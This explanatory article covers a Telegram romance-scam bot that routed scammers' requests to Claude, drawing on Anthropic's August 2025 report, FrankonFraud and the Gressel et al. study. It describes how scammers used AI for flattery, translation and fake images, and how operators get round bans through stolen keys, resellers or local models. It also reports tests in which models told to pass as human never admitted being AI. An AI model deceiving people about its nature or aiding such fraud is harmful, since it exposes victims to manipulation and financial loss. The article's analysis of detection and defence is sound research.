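# The Telegram romance-scam bot that used Claude, reported by Anthropic in August 2025

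## Romance scams and Anthropic's August 2025 report

The Telegram romance-scam bot was an automated account on the messaging app Telegram that offered AI-written messages and other AI tools to people running romance scams. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disclosed the case on 27 August 2025. Claude is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text in response to text. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) states that the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and that its operators advertised Claude as a "high EQ model", where EQ stands for emotional quotient, or emotional intelligence.

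A romance scam is a fraud in which someone feigns affection online to win a person's trust and then takes their money. Romance baiting is a romance scam that ends in a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Many people call it "pig butchering", the fraudsters' own term, which likens giving a victim attention to fattening a pig for slaughter. INTERPOL (2024) asked the public and the police to stop using that term, arguing that it shames victims and so keeps them from going to the authorities.

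Anthropic used the broader term and did not specify which kind of scam the bot's customers ran. Its investigators noted that the bot's channels were mostly in Chinese and its targets were abroad. That fits the romance-baiting industry of Southeast Asia, though it does not prove a connection. Romance baiting is the form that researchers have documented best, and how it works explains why anyone would want a bot like this one.

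### How a romance-baiting scam runs

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 romance-scam insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held higher posts such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers split the scam into three stages, which they named Hook, Line and Sinker.

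**Hook** is mass first contact. Workers send "wrong number" texts or write from dating and social media profiles, often set up with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. One real opener in the study came from a "Nicole" asking whether she had reached Mary. Anyone who answers politely gets more questions. A Malaysian trafficking survivor recalled having to collect a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue, looking for money and signs of susceptibility, such as loneliness or a lack of scepticism. Workers dropped people who had little to lose, replied rarely or kept voicing doubts. They steered promising targets to an encrypted app, outside the first platform's safety checks.

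**Line** is the long middle of the scam and consists of weeks or months of daily messages. The worker plays a character with a consistent history, usually attractive and wealthy. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a trade chosen because most men would not ask much about it and because it made her look financially independent. Most of the talk is trivial. In one exchange that Gressel and colleagues reproduce, the victim apologises for falling asleep early and the scammer reminds him to eat lunch on time. The scammer introduces investment only gradually, as friendly mentoring from someone who has done well. Video calls are rare, and the operation uses face-swapping software or a stand-in for them.

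In the **sinker** stage, the scammers take the money. A senior specialist takes over the conversation and brings the victim onto a fake trading platform. These platforms are cheap, and one worker had heard that a copy with source code cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The victim sees early gains and can often withdraw some real money, which makes the platform look legitimate. The scammers then press the victim to invest more. When the victim tries to cash out, they invent fees, freeze accounts and claim "system errors". Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. One victim in the study wrote that he had paid in 80,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, but could not afford the last 40,000.

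Much of this work happens in scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers, some of them trafficked, run online scams. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are purpose-built, with offices and dormitories, and others occupy former casinos or apartment blocks. The companies inside have HR departments and formal training. They also threaten workers who miss quotas and keep them in debt through inflated charges, in one case for "breathing seaside air". UN News (2026), summarising a report by the UN human rights office, reported estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia and that the industry's yearly revenue worldwide is roughly $64 billion. Both figures cover all kinds of online scams, so those for romance baiting alone are lower by an unknown amount.

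Gressel and colleagues mapped the roles in one division of a scam company in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched, and staffing data that HR personnel confirmed. About 260 people, or 87% of the staff, wrote messages for the Hook and Line stages. The other 13%, about 40 people, were upper management, who handled the Sinker stage along with strategy, money laundering and the technical systems.

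The paper then applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but data from one division can't support that. A compound with a different mix of scams could have quite different proportions. The evidence for the underlying pattern is stronger, because insiders across all 145 interviews described junior workers handing victims over to senior specialists once trust was secure.

This division of labour makes text written to order valuable. Most of the payroll goes on typing, and each worker may have dozens of conversations open at once, often with people in other countries and other languages. The companies already try to standardise the job with playbooks and scripts. One survivor described copying and pasting set dialogue, and being trained to give the target "emotional value". But a script can only cover what its author foresaw. A victim who mentions a sick mother or a bad night's sleep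 expects a fluent reply about it, in the voice of the character who has been writing for weeks. A trafficked worker with a quota may have neither the language skills nor the patience to write one. A language model can produce such a reply in seconds for a worker who cannot write warmly in English but can ask for it.

### From a Telegram chat to an AI model

A Telegram bot is an automated account that answers users' commands. According to *Bots*, Telegram's introduction for developers, bots need no phone number, and each connects to a server that its owner runs. A bot's "intelligence" therefore comes from the owner's program on that server, outside Telegram. Telegram hosts more than 10 million bots. It doesn't charge developers to use the platform, so an owner's main expense is probably the service behind the bot, in this case the AI models.

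To reach a model, the owner's program uses an API (application programming interface), the interface through which one program sends requests to another. Anthropic's *API overview* lists what a developer needs for Claude: an account, and normally a key, a secret string of characters that goes out with every request and identifies the customer. Anthropic did not publish the romance bot's code or design, but any bot of this type works in roughly the following way:

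1. The scammer opens a chat with the bot and types a request, for example for a compliment to pay to a target.
2. Telegram passes the message to the owner's server.
3. The owner's program adds any standing instructions of its own and sends the whole text to the model's API, with the key.
4. The model writes a reply, and the API returns it to the server.
5. The server posts the reply in the Telegram chat, and the scammer copies it into the conversation with the victim.

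To the scammer, all this looks like an ordinary chat. Slides from the fraud newsletter FrankonFraud's *Super-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (2025) show users of a bot called Super-AI typing a prompt into Telegram's message bar and getting an answer within seconds.

In this arrangement, the victim never interacts with the bot. Telegram's rules also suggest this, since a bot cannot start a conversation with a user and its chats carry a "bot" label that would reveal it to the victim. Telegram does let business customers connect a bot that answers messages through their personal account, so a fully automatic version is possible in principle, but Anthropic did not describe one. Its one illustration shows a user asking the bot to compliment a potential victim, with a human deciding what to send.

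The arrangement also limits what an AI company can see. Thousands of scammers may use the bot, but their requests can all reach the model under the owner's key, as the traffic of one customer. Even that customer may be hard to identify, because keys can change hands and Anthropic also supplies Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, some of which those companies operate themselves. In a later case described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic did not disclose in the August 2025 report which route the romance bot used to access Claude.

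### What the August 2025 report contains

Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Jacob Klein wrote the report for Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates serious misuse of the company's models. They said they wanted to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their own defences. They presented the cases as examples and gave no figures on how common each kind of misuse was. They wrote that the cases "likely reflect consistent patterns" across all the most advanced AI models, which is a reasonable guess, but the report has no data from other companies to support it.

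Six cases on hacking and North Korean job fraud come first:

- A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from what may have been 17 or more organisations and extort them.
- North Korean workers relied on Claude to win and keep remote technology jobs under false identities.
- A seller based in the UK built ransomware with Claude's help and priced it at $400 to $1,200.
- A Chinese group used Claude for nine months against critical infrastructure in Vietnam.
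- North Korean hackers opened accounts, which Anthropic's automated checks caught before the group had sent a single prompt.
- A Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malware that evades detection.

The next chapter, on fraud, describes four cases. In the first, a member of a Russian-language hacking forum used Claude to profile people from stealer logs, the files that malware copies off an infected computer. In the second, a Spanish-speaking operator used Claude Code to maintain a shop for stolen credit cards. The third is the romance bot, and the fourth is a service that sells synthetic identities, which are made-up people for use in fraud.

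Moix, Lebedev and Klein introduced these cases as parts of an "end-to-end fraud supply chain" that runs from data analysis to monetisation. But Anthropic gave no evidence that any of the four actors knew, supplied or bought from another, and the languages and venues it did name have little in common. The chain seems to be the report's way of organising the cases, and the romance bot fits it poorly. The chapter's four closing lessons cover targeting, criminal infrastructure, resilience to blocking and technical evasion, but not persuasion, which was the bot's sole purpose.

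The romance-scam case takes up one page of the report, compared with seven for the extortion operation and four for the North Korean workers. The page contains a two-sentence introduction, five bullet points on the bot's functions, two sentences on impact, two on the probable operators and one redacted screenshot. It has no paragraph on what Anthropic did about the problem, whereas the report's three longest cases each end with one.

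Most people who heard about the report probably did not hear about the bot. Anthropic's web announcement summarises the extortion, North Korean employment and ransomware cases but does not describe the bot. Its closest reference is a passing mention of "the use of multiple AI agents to commit fraud". Early coverage had a similar emphasis. *Anthropic Warns of 'Sophisticated' Cybercrime Via Claude LLM*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, which dates the release to Wednesday 27 August, opened with the company's statement that agentic AI "has been weaponized". The BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* led with the extortion and the North Korean jobs.

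The fraud chapter also appears to contain editing errors, so it calls for some care. Apart from its heading and a one-sentence introduction, the case description on the synthetic identities page repeats the stolen-card page word for word, including the tactics, impact and actor profile. It therefore describes the synthetic-identity service as rotating between three card-checking services and processing stolen cards in batches. This leaves the fourth case with no usable detail. The stealer-log page may have a smaller error of the same kind, since its sentence about refining "evasion techniques" also appears in the Russian-speaking developer's case, where it makes more sense. The table of contents is off by one page throughout the chapter.

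The page on the romance bot shares no text with the neighbouring pages, and its details fit its subject. But nobody seems to have proofread the chapter closely, and the page doesn't explain, for example, who counted the "over 10,000 monthly users" or how.

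## How the bot worked

Anthropic's page describes what the bot offered, in which languages and to how many people. FrankonFraud shows more closely how scammers used such a service, in two articles and a set of slides about Super-AI published in June 2025. Anthropic never used that name, but its page on the romance bot links to FrankonFraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT*, and the two descriptions match well. Both mention Chinese-speaking customers, "high EQ" replies, compliments on request and Claude as one of several models. FrankonFraud names ChatGPT as the other source of Super-AI's text, and the account name that Anthropic published contains the word "ChatGPT". Super-AI and the bot Anthropic reported are therefore very probably the same service, although Anthropic did not say so outright.

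### From request to reply

Users operated the bot by typing short commands, each of which called up one function. According to Anthropic, the bot sent requests for emotionally intelligent replies to Claude and requests for pictures to other models, which the company did not name. A scammer could use all the models from one chat window, without opening an account with any AI company.

The exchange in Anthropic's screenshot began when a user uploaded a photo of a man in a tie and asked how best to compliment him, according to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* (Field, 2025), an article for the technology site The Verge. To answer, a model has to find something in the picture to praise and phrase the praise as a person might in a chat. Claude accepts images, so it could have done this alone, but another model may have described the photo first.

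FrankonFraud found that Super-AI's users typed many of their requests into the service's Telegram channel, where any visitor could read them and the answers. Strangers could therefore see the targets' photographs and private remarks without the targets knowing.

Outsiders know what scammers asked for because the channel was open, but it probably shows only part of the traffic. Telegram users can add a bot to groups and channels or message it directly, and nobody outside the service would have seen the direct messages. FrankonFraud also chose its examples to warn readers about fraud, so they don't show which requests were most common.

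### What scammers asked for

Anthropic credits Claude with one function, writing the "high emotional intelligence" responses. "High EQ" is an everyday expression in Chinese for being tactful and good with people, and here it was used as a sales label. Neither Anthropic nor FrankonFraud compared Claude's replies with those of other models, so the label is weak evidence that Claude was better at this than other models.

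The bot's second selling point was its support for several languages, for use on targets in the US, Japan and Korea, according to Anthropic's page. Anthropic's investigators thought this let non-native speakers write persuasive messages without the usual linguistic warning signs, such as clumsy grammar.

One of FrankonFraud's slides shows a user asking for an English translation of a Chinese message to a man called Peter. The writer misses their talks, warns him that too little rest will raise his blood pressure, compliments his daughter's looks, and looks forward to going to the supermarket together. The affection and personal details were already in the Chinese text, so the model only had to translate it. An ordinary translation program could have done that too, though perhaps less naturally.

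Anthropic mentions pictures only for "profile enhancement", which presumably means making a fake profile more attractive or believable. FrankonFraud saw a wider range of uses, many of them as false evidence for the scammer's story. One user wanted scenery from Sydney, and another wanted a picture to show that the character had been in hospital, which could explain a silence or win sympathy. FrankonFraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* also describes a request for a picture of an American woman holding up three fingers, which the bot supplied immediately. The article doesn't explain the gesture, but a wary target might well ask for one, because a scammer using stolen photos would be unlikely to have a match.

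Users could also upload two photographs and get back a still image with the face swapped within seconds. Scammers needed separate software for live video calls, and FrankonFraud names one such product, Haotian AI.

Anthropic also lists replies tailored to "various stages of romance scams", but gives no example for any stage. Most of the requests FrankonFraud describes would suit the long middle of a scam, and none concerns a trading platform or a payment. That may be because senior specialists usually take over for the money stage and need less help with small talk. It may also just reflect which examples FrankonFraud chose.

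### A reply about "deep fatherly love"

FrankonFraud describes one exchange in enough detail to distinguish the model's work from the scammer's. An elderly target had said his daughter wanted him to move to California so she could help him, but he didn't want to get in her way. The scammer gave this to Super-AI, which returned an answer about the man's "deep fatherly love".

The man's remark is hard to answer well. He is worried about being a burden, he may not want to admit that he needs help, and the decision is a family matter in which an online acquaintance has no obvious say. A worker with weak English might just ask when he plans to move, or say that California is nice. The model's answer presents his reluctance as a sign of how much he loves his daughter, which flatters him and makes him feel understood. The scammer did not have to come up with that interpretation or put it into English.

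The scammer still had to do nearly everything else. They had to find the man, invent the character he believed he was talking to and keep him interested until he was willing to discuss his family. They then had to notice that this message needed more than a stock reply, give the bot the background and judge whether the answer fitted the character's usual voice. A solemn line about fatherhood would look odd from someone who had been joking for weeks. The scammer also had to remember the daughter afterwards, because a relative who lives nearby is more likely to notice large transfers.

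The model's contribution therefore varied a good deal between requests. It translated a finished message to Peter, but in this exchange it came up with the emotional point itself. In both cases a person chose what to ask and what to send. Some rival products promised more automation. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by the Washington research nonprofit C4ADS, describes companies that built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into other software for scammers.

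### Members, users and victims

Anthropic reported that the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. FrankonFraud reported that the Super-AI channel had more than 81,000 members in one article and more than 131,000 in the other.

The dates do not support reading the last two figures as growth. Both articles are from June 2025, and the one with the higher figure is probably older, because it has the lower post number on FrankonFraud's site and appeared within days of a report by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on misuse of its models. There is no public explanation for the difference. If both figures describe the same channel, membership fell by about 50,000 in a short time, perhaps because Telegram removed fake accounts or the operators moved to a new channel. FrankonFraud may also have counted two different channels, since Anthropic mentions "linked channels".

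Anthropic's count of monthly users is a better guide to the bot's activity than channel membership, even though it is by far the smallest figure. A monthly user is an account that has used the bot within a month. A member is an account that has joined a channel, perhaps a year ago, and may never have typed a request. Channel owners can also buy fake members to look popular.

Anthropic may have taken its user figure from Telegram. *Official Promotion of Mini Apps and Bots*, an article from the unofficial Telegram news channel tginfo, reported that the app had again begun to display monthly active users for some bots. The channel's readers saw the count only on bots with more than 10,000, though the editors did not know whether this was a fixed rule. Anthropic could have read such a count without access to the operators' records. In that case, the figure would include everyone who used any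 of the bot's functions, even people who only wanted a face swap and never received text from Claude.

Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with scammers. One person can run several accounts, and a team can share one. Some accounts belonged to onlookers, including the fraud researchers who were watching the channel.

None of the three figures measures the number of victims. Most conversations never lead to a payment, and one long conversation can produce many requests to the bot. Ten thousand users could have targeted far more than 10,000 people and taken money from only a small share of them.

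### The operators and the undisclosed details

Anthropic did not name an operator, and it based its suggestion of "potential Chinese operations" on the language of the service and its channels. The language is good evidence of which customers the operators wanted, but weaker evidence of the operators' nationality or location, because many Chinese-speaking scam companies work from Southeast Asia. It is also unclear whether the operators ran scams themselves or only supplied tools to people who did.

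FrankonFraud reported that Super-AI gave scammers free access to Claude and OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how the operators made money. Somebody was presumably still paying for the models. The operators may have used the free service to advertise paid products or run it on someone else's API key, but there is no public evidence for either.

The evidence that Claude wrote the "high EQ" replies is fairly good. FrankonFraud wrote only that Super-AI "claims to use" Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic stated as a fact that the bot used Claude, and it is the only party that could check this against its own records. Its page does not mention such a check, which would have been worth reporting because a seller can easily pass off a cheaper model as a famous one. Field reported that Anthropic had banned the associated accounts in every case study. If that includes this one, Anthropic must have traced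 at least some of the bot's traffic.

Several basic facts about the service are missing from Anthropic's account:

- which Claude model the bot used, and for how long
- how the operators got access to Claude
- how many requests Claude received, and whether Anthropic matched them to particular accounts
- what instructions the operators' program added to users' requests, and whether Claude refused any of them
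- how many targets sent money after receiving messages from the bot, and how much they lost

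## How the bot was found and why its messages are hard to detect

Anthropic's investigators wrote that they identified the bot after "a lead from an independent researcher", whom they did not name. The lead probably came from FrankonFraud, because Anthropic linked to its post on Super-AI, but other people were also watching such tools. FrankonFraud cites Gary Warner of Dark Tower, whose team had been monitoring the Telegram channel of a similar product, Hello GPT.

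Anthropic found several other cases in the report on its own. Its automated checks caught the North Korean hackers' new accounts, probably because the group reused internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic found the Russian-speaking malware developer through Clio, its automated tool for analysing how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Analysts found the data extortionist and the Chinese group through threat hunting, which means searching for suspicious activity without waiting for an alarm. Public reporting led Anthropic to the North Korean remote workers, so that case, like the romance bot, began with outside help.

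Anthropic's systems may have flagged some of the bot's requests before the outside lead came in, without anyone connecting them to a service for scammers. The researcher could see what the service was for because its users discussed their targets in an open channel. Only Anthropic could check the account records and the requests to Claude.

### Whether Anthropic banned the accounts

Anthropic has never said that it banned this bot's accounts. Its August 2025 report mentioned bans for the extortion operation, the North Korean workers, the ransomware seller and the North Korean hackers. For the Chinese group, it mentioned extra monitoring and sharing intelligence with authorities. It described no response in the other five cases, the Russian-speaking developer and everything in the fraud chapter, which includes the bot. The omission probably reflects how briefly Anthropic wrote up the smaller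 cases. Its web announcement mentioned bans only for the three cases it summarised, and the bot was not one of them. In September 2026, Anthropic called the bot a "cousin" of a newer dating-app case. It included a paragraph on bans in the newer case but did not say what had happened to the bot.

Some summaries were more definite about bans. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* stated that the company "banned all implicated accounts upon detection", a broader claim than any in the report. Field's similar statement about every case study deserves more weight because Field had interviewed Jacob Klein, one of the report's three authors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* described the romance bot without reporting a ban.

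Anthropic had grounds for a ban. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force at the time, prohibited generating content for scams and building products that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, though it did not name romance fraud. A new version took effect on 15 September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025). The current *Usage Policy* still has no separate rule on romance fraud, but its fraud rule now covers social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money, information or access), and the policy prohibits unauthorised resale of Claude. Both versions allow Anthropic to suspend or terminate a violator's access but don't require it to.

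A ban is therefore likely but not documented. The operators may also not have had their own account. If they reached Claude through a stolen key or a reseller, Anthropic would have had to cancel the key or act against the reseller.

Anthropic's overall ban figures can't settle the matter, because they cover every kind of violation and the company does not report fraud separately. It banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half, when the report on the bot came out (Anthropic, 2026). In the latest period, January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). Much of the growth may come from fake accounts that resellers create in bulk, since one network in the September 2026 report had 5,380 of them.

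### Why a kind message raises no alarm

The compliments and translations that scammers requested in FrankonFraud's slides look innocent by themselves, since a shy dater or a couple without a common language might ask for the same things. *Romance-baiting scam* (OpenAI, 2025) describes similarly plain requests in an earlier case, where the accounts OpenAI banned had been translating and generating short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English.

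Blocking requests for warm messages would mostly affect innocent people. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of every million such requests come from scammers. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would stop 90 scam requests and about 10,000 honest ones, so more than 99% of the requests it stopped would be honest.

The request is harmful because the scammer is using a false identity, sending similar messages to other targets, and planning to ask for money. The scammer has no reason to include any of this in the request, and the model receives only the part of the conversation that the scammer copies out. Since all the bot's requests can reach Anthropic under one API key, one scammer's messages to one victim may be scattered among thousands of others, with nothing to link them.

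Gressel and colleagues tested whether models told to pass as human would admit to being an AI when challenged. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 the instructions they had written for a chatbot in their trust experiment, then put each of five questions and challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", to each model 20 times. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI.

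That is a serious weakness when a model talks to the victim directly, but fixing it would have done little about the Telegram bot, because a victim who asked "Are you a bot?" would have been asking a person, who could truthfully answer no. Anthropic's rule that chatbots must identify themselves to the people they talk to doesn't help either, because the people talking to this bot were scammers who knew they were using AI. Gressel and colleagues also suggest that users give a partner they suspect a task that people do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles, but a human scammer would pass that test.

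### A test of three content filters

Gressel and colleagues also tested three content filters that developers can add to their own products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. These filters automatically label a message as harmful or harmless.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues because, for ethical reasons, they would not send real victims' conversations to outside services. Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and used tactics from a scammer playbook, including flattery, invented traumas, hints of wealth and talk of a shared future. GPT-4.1 then checked that the tactics were present, and three experts on these scams reviewed a random 40% of the dialogues. For comparison, the researchers also generated 250 dialogues each of tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chat. The tax scams were short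 and threatening. In the e-commerce scams, the scammer pretended to have overpaid and demanded a refund.

Each filter checked every turn separately, and a single alarm counted as flagging the whole dialogue.

| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
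| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, and the other two filters flagged a few. The researchers read the flagged dialogues and found that every flag was a mistake. In one, OpenAI's filter had labelled a friendly remark about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. The researchers therefore put the real detection rate at zero.

The length of the dialogues may explain much of the 18.8%. A week of chat contained 210 to 350 turns, and any one of them could set off the filter. One false alarm in every 1,000 to 2,000 turns would flag about that share of the conversations.

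Llama Guard 3 is the most useful comparison because it flagged explicit scams, under categories such as non-violent crime and privacy, but not friendly chat that followed a scammer's playbook. OpenAI and Google designed their tools mainly to catch toxic or harmful speech, and neither tool flagged any tax or e-commerce scams. Their failure to detect romance baiting therefore shows only that they are the wrong tools for detecting fraud.

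The test is limited because a language model wrote the dialogues, and real scammers may be clumsier, more repetitive or more openly manipulative. The dialogues also stop before the sinker stage, when talk of deposits and fees might have set off Llama Guard 3. On the other hand, the filters were given every turn of the conversation, while the company behind a model may see only scattered requests.

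Most importantly, these were public filters, and AI companies also run internal monitoring. In an earlier account of misuse cases, Anthropic said it combined classifiers, which check requests and replies, with techniques that look for patterns across many conversations. Nobody outside the company has tested how well that system detects romance scams. Gressel and colleagues reported their findings to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in August 2025, the month Anthropic published the romance-bot case. There is no public sign that the two were connected.

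### Remedies and ways around them

Gressel and colleagues propose judging whole conversations instead of single messages. A detection model would look for a pattern over time, such as quickly growing intimacy followed by talk of money. This could work for an app that sends its full chats to a model. It would have been much harder with the Telegram bot, because Anthropic may never have received a full chat. A senior specialist also usually takes over when money comes up, so the messages about investment might never reach the model that wrote the compliments. Messaging and dating platforms carry more of the conversation, but scammers move their targets to encrypted apps early on.

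A bot is easier to detect from an account's overall activity than from single messages. One request for a compliment is weak evidence of a scam, but few API keys send thousands of requests for affectionate messages to different strangers, written in Chinese for readers of English, Japanese or Korean. Payment details and internet addresses can add to the suspicion. Still, an honest translation app or dating coach could produce similar traffic, so a person would have to investigate before banning anyone. Operators can also spread their requests over many keys or hide among a reseller's other customers. In a 2026 case about virus research, Anthropic traced one account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

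Identity checks would make it harder for banned users to return under a new name. Anthropic can now require users to prove their identity when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or of use from countries where it does not offer Claude, and it bans accounts that fail. A company could check every API customer, though this would delay honest customers and reduce their privacy. But scam companies already buy identities for their dating profiles, and could presumably buy them for this too. Someone using a stolen key would avoid the check, because the key's real owner has already passed it. Even a perfect check would identify only the person who runs a bot, not the thousands who use it.

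Companies can also share what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and uncovered a network of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from Poipet, Cambodia. The users combined romance scams with fake investments, gambling offers and police impersonation. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed technical details to other companies and the authorities. WhatsApp and OpenAI could each see a different part of the fraud, much as FrankonFraud and Anthropic could with the Telegram bot.

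Sharing leads helps only if someone finds a lead and the recipient acts on it. A bot that worked entirely through private messages would give outsiders much less to find than Super-AI's open channel did. Anthropic published the bot's account name, so Telegram and the makers of the other models could have investigated, but the company did not say whether it had contacted them.

People also use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, OpenAI reported. A target who pastes in several weeks of messages gives the model the context that the scammer left out. But the target must already have doubts to do this, and a romance scammer spends those weeks trying to remove them.

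### What a ban achieves

When Anthropic bans an account, the account's key stops working, and any bot using it loses Claude. But this bot already offered several models. To replace Claude, its operators would have had to change the program on their server to send "high EQ" requests to another company's model. Their customers could have kept using the same Telegram chat, perhaps noticing a slightly different style. The scam software that C4ADS investigated also used several companies' models, so if one company banned it, the others' models would still be available.

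If every AI company banned the operators, they could still download a model and run it on their own computers, where no company could read their requests or ban them. Gressel and colleagues note that criminals can use versions with the safety training disabled. The operators would have to pay for the hardware and might get weaker replies, but a short compliment or a translation doesn't need the best model.

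Banned customers also come back. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virus researchers covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform could also send it to a competitor's model. The platform's operator may have had more money and skill than the romance bot's operators, but none of these methods is specific to biology.

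A ban still takes up the operators' time, forces them to find new accounts and may lose them users while the service is down. After a few such interruptions, the operators of a free bot might decide that Claude isn't worth the trouble. The investigation behind a ban can also give Anthropic internet addresses, payment details and standing instructions that help it recognise the operators' next account.

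Scammers who lose a shared bot can open their own accounts with an AI company, as those in Poipet apparently did. That would make them somewhat easier to detect, because each scammer's requests would be grouped under their own account and the company could compare what that person wrote to different targets.

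## Whether AI makes romance fraud larger or more effective

Anthropic (2025) argued that AI can "dramatically lower barriers" to this kind of fraud, partly by helping non-native speakers avoid the usual language errors. Its evidence was the Telegram bot's features and user numbers. These suggest demand for the bot, but its users may not have earned any more by using it. The evidence is strongest that romance scammers use AI, weaker that AI works better on their targets, and weakest that it increases the total harm.

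### What scammers use AI for

Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on described ChatGPT as part of their daily work. Workers copied text into and out of ChatGPT by hand. They used it to polish rough drafts, translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and draft replies based on a victim's latest messages or the whole chat. Super-AI's users used their bot for much the same tasks. Insiders said they had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance. Of the 34, 30 mentioned using VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT.

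Automation was still at the pilot stage. Fewer than 35% of these insiders described experiments such as generating many versions of a "wrong number" text, or having one worker use AI drafts to answer several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues heard of no case in which AI ran the long middle stage of a scam alone. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than API use. That comparison dates from 2024 and 2025, when API prices were already falling, and it assumes that scammers pay for access, which they don't if they use a stolen key or a free bot.

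The researchers found their interviewees through NGOs, survivor networks and their own contacts, so "34 of 34" can't be generalized to all scammers. Still, that result would be surprising if AI were rare in this business.

Working with the Associated Press, C4ADS interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and then examined the programs they used. One was KT Smart Translation, which translates chats in more than 100 languages and includes a role-play chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A worker can give the chatbot facts about a profession, and it stores them and uses them to suggest replies. Someone with little schooling could then pose as a surgeon, for example, and answer a target's follow-up questions. Another program, SCRM Champion, uses OpenAI's models to automate replies across 15 messaging and social media platforms.

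A third program, CloudSeven, lets managers monitor their workers by taking random screenshots of their computers and producing AI-written reports on their behaviour. C4ADS found connections to more than 20 AI models and providers in CloudSeven's code, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Code of this kind lists the models a customer could choose, and C4ADS had no usage records for any of these programs. It also could not determine which models, if any, the monitoring component used. The code is therefore only weak evidence that Claude was used to monitor workers, and it is not evidence that Claude was used to write to victims.

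OpenAI has a more direct view because its investigators can read what scammers typed. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of them added AI to their existing methods, and most of their requests were for translation and other simple tasks. One group wrote a conversation between half a dozen invented investors in Chinese, had ChatGPT translate it in a single block, and then acted it out in a WhatsApp group for a newcomer, who was an OpenAI investigator. Some Cambodian scammers told the model to leave out em dashes, probably because readers saw them as a sign of AI.

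These findings support the part of Anthropic's claim about language. Scammers who write poor English, Japanese or Spanish use AI to help them, and translation is the most consistent use across all three bodies of evidence.

### A seven-day test of trust

It is harder to establish whether the help works, because nobody can ethically run a romance scam as an experiment. Gressel and colleagues tested something close to the trust-building stage. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked each to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a trained human, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o writing summaries and stepping in during outages. Both followed agendas drawn from scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each tried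 to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The participants then filled in questionnaires about trust before learning that one partner had been an AI.

Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study, 22 finished. They trusted the AI more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in 1,000. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004). It also scored higher on reliability, but that gap could more easily be chance (p = 0.076). One participant called the AI's company "almost addictive". Another briefly suspected that the partner was an AI because its answers were so caring, but asked about it and believed the denial.

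More people also installed the app the AI recommended (46%) than the one the human partner recommended (18%), or about 10 people against 4 in a group of 22. The p-value of 0.007 applies to the trust scores, not to these installations. Every participant had both partners, so the strength of this result depends on how many people installed only one of the two apps, which can't be worked out from the percentages. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, it gives about 0.18, which most researchers would not count as a finding. The apps also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app.

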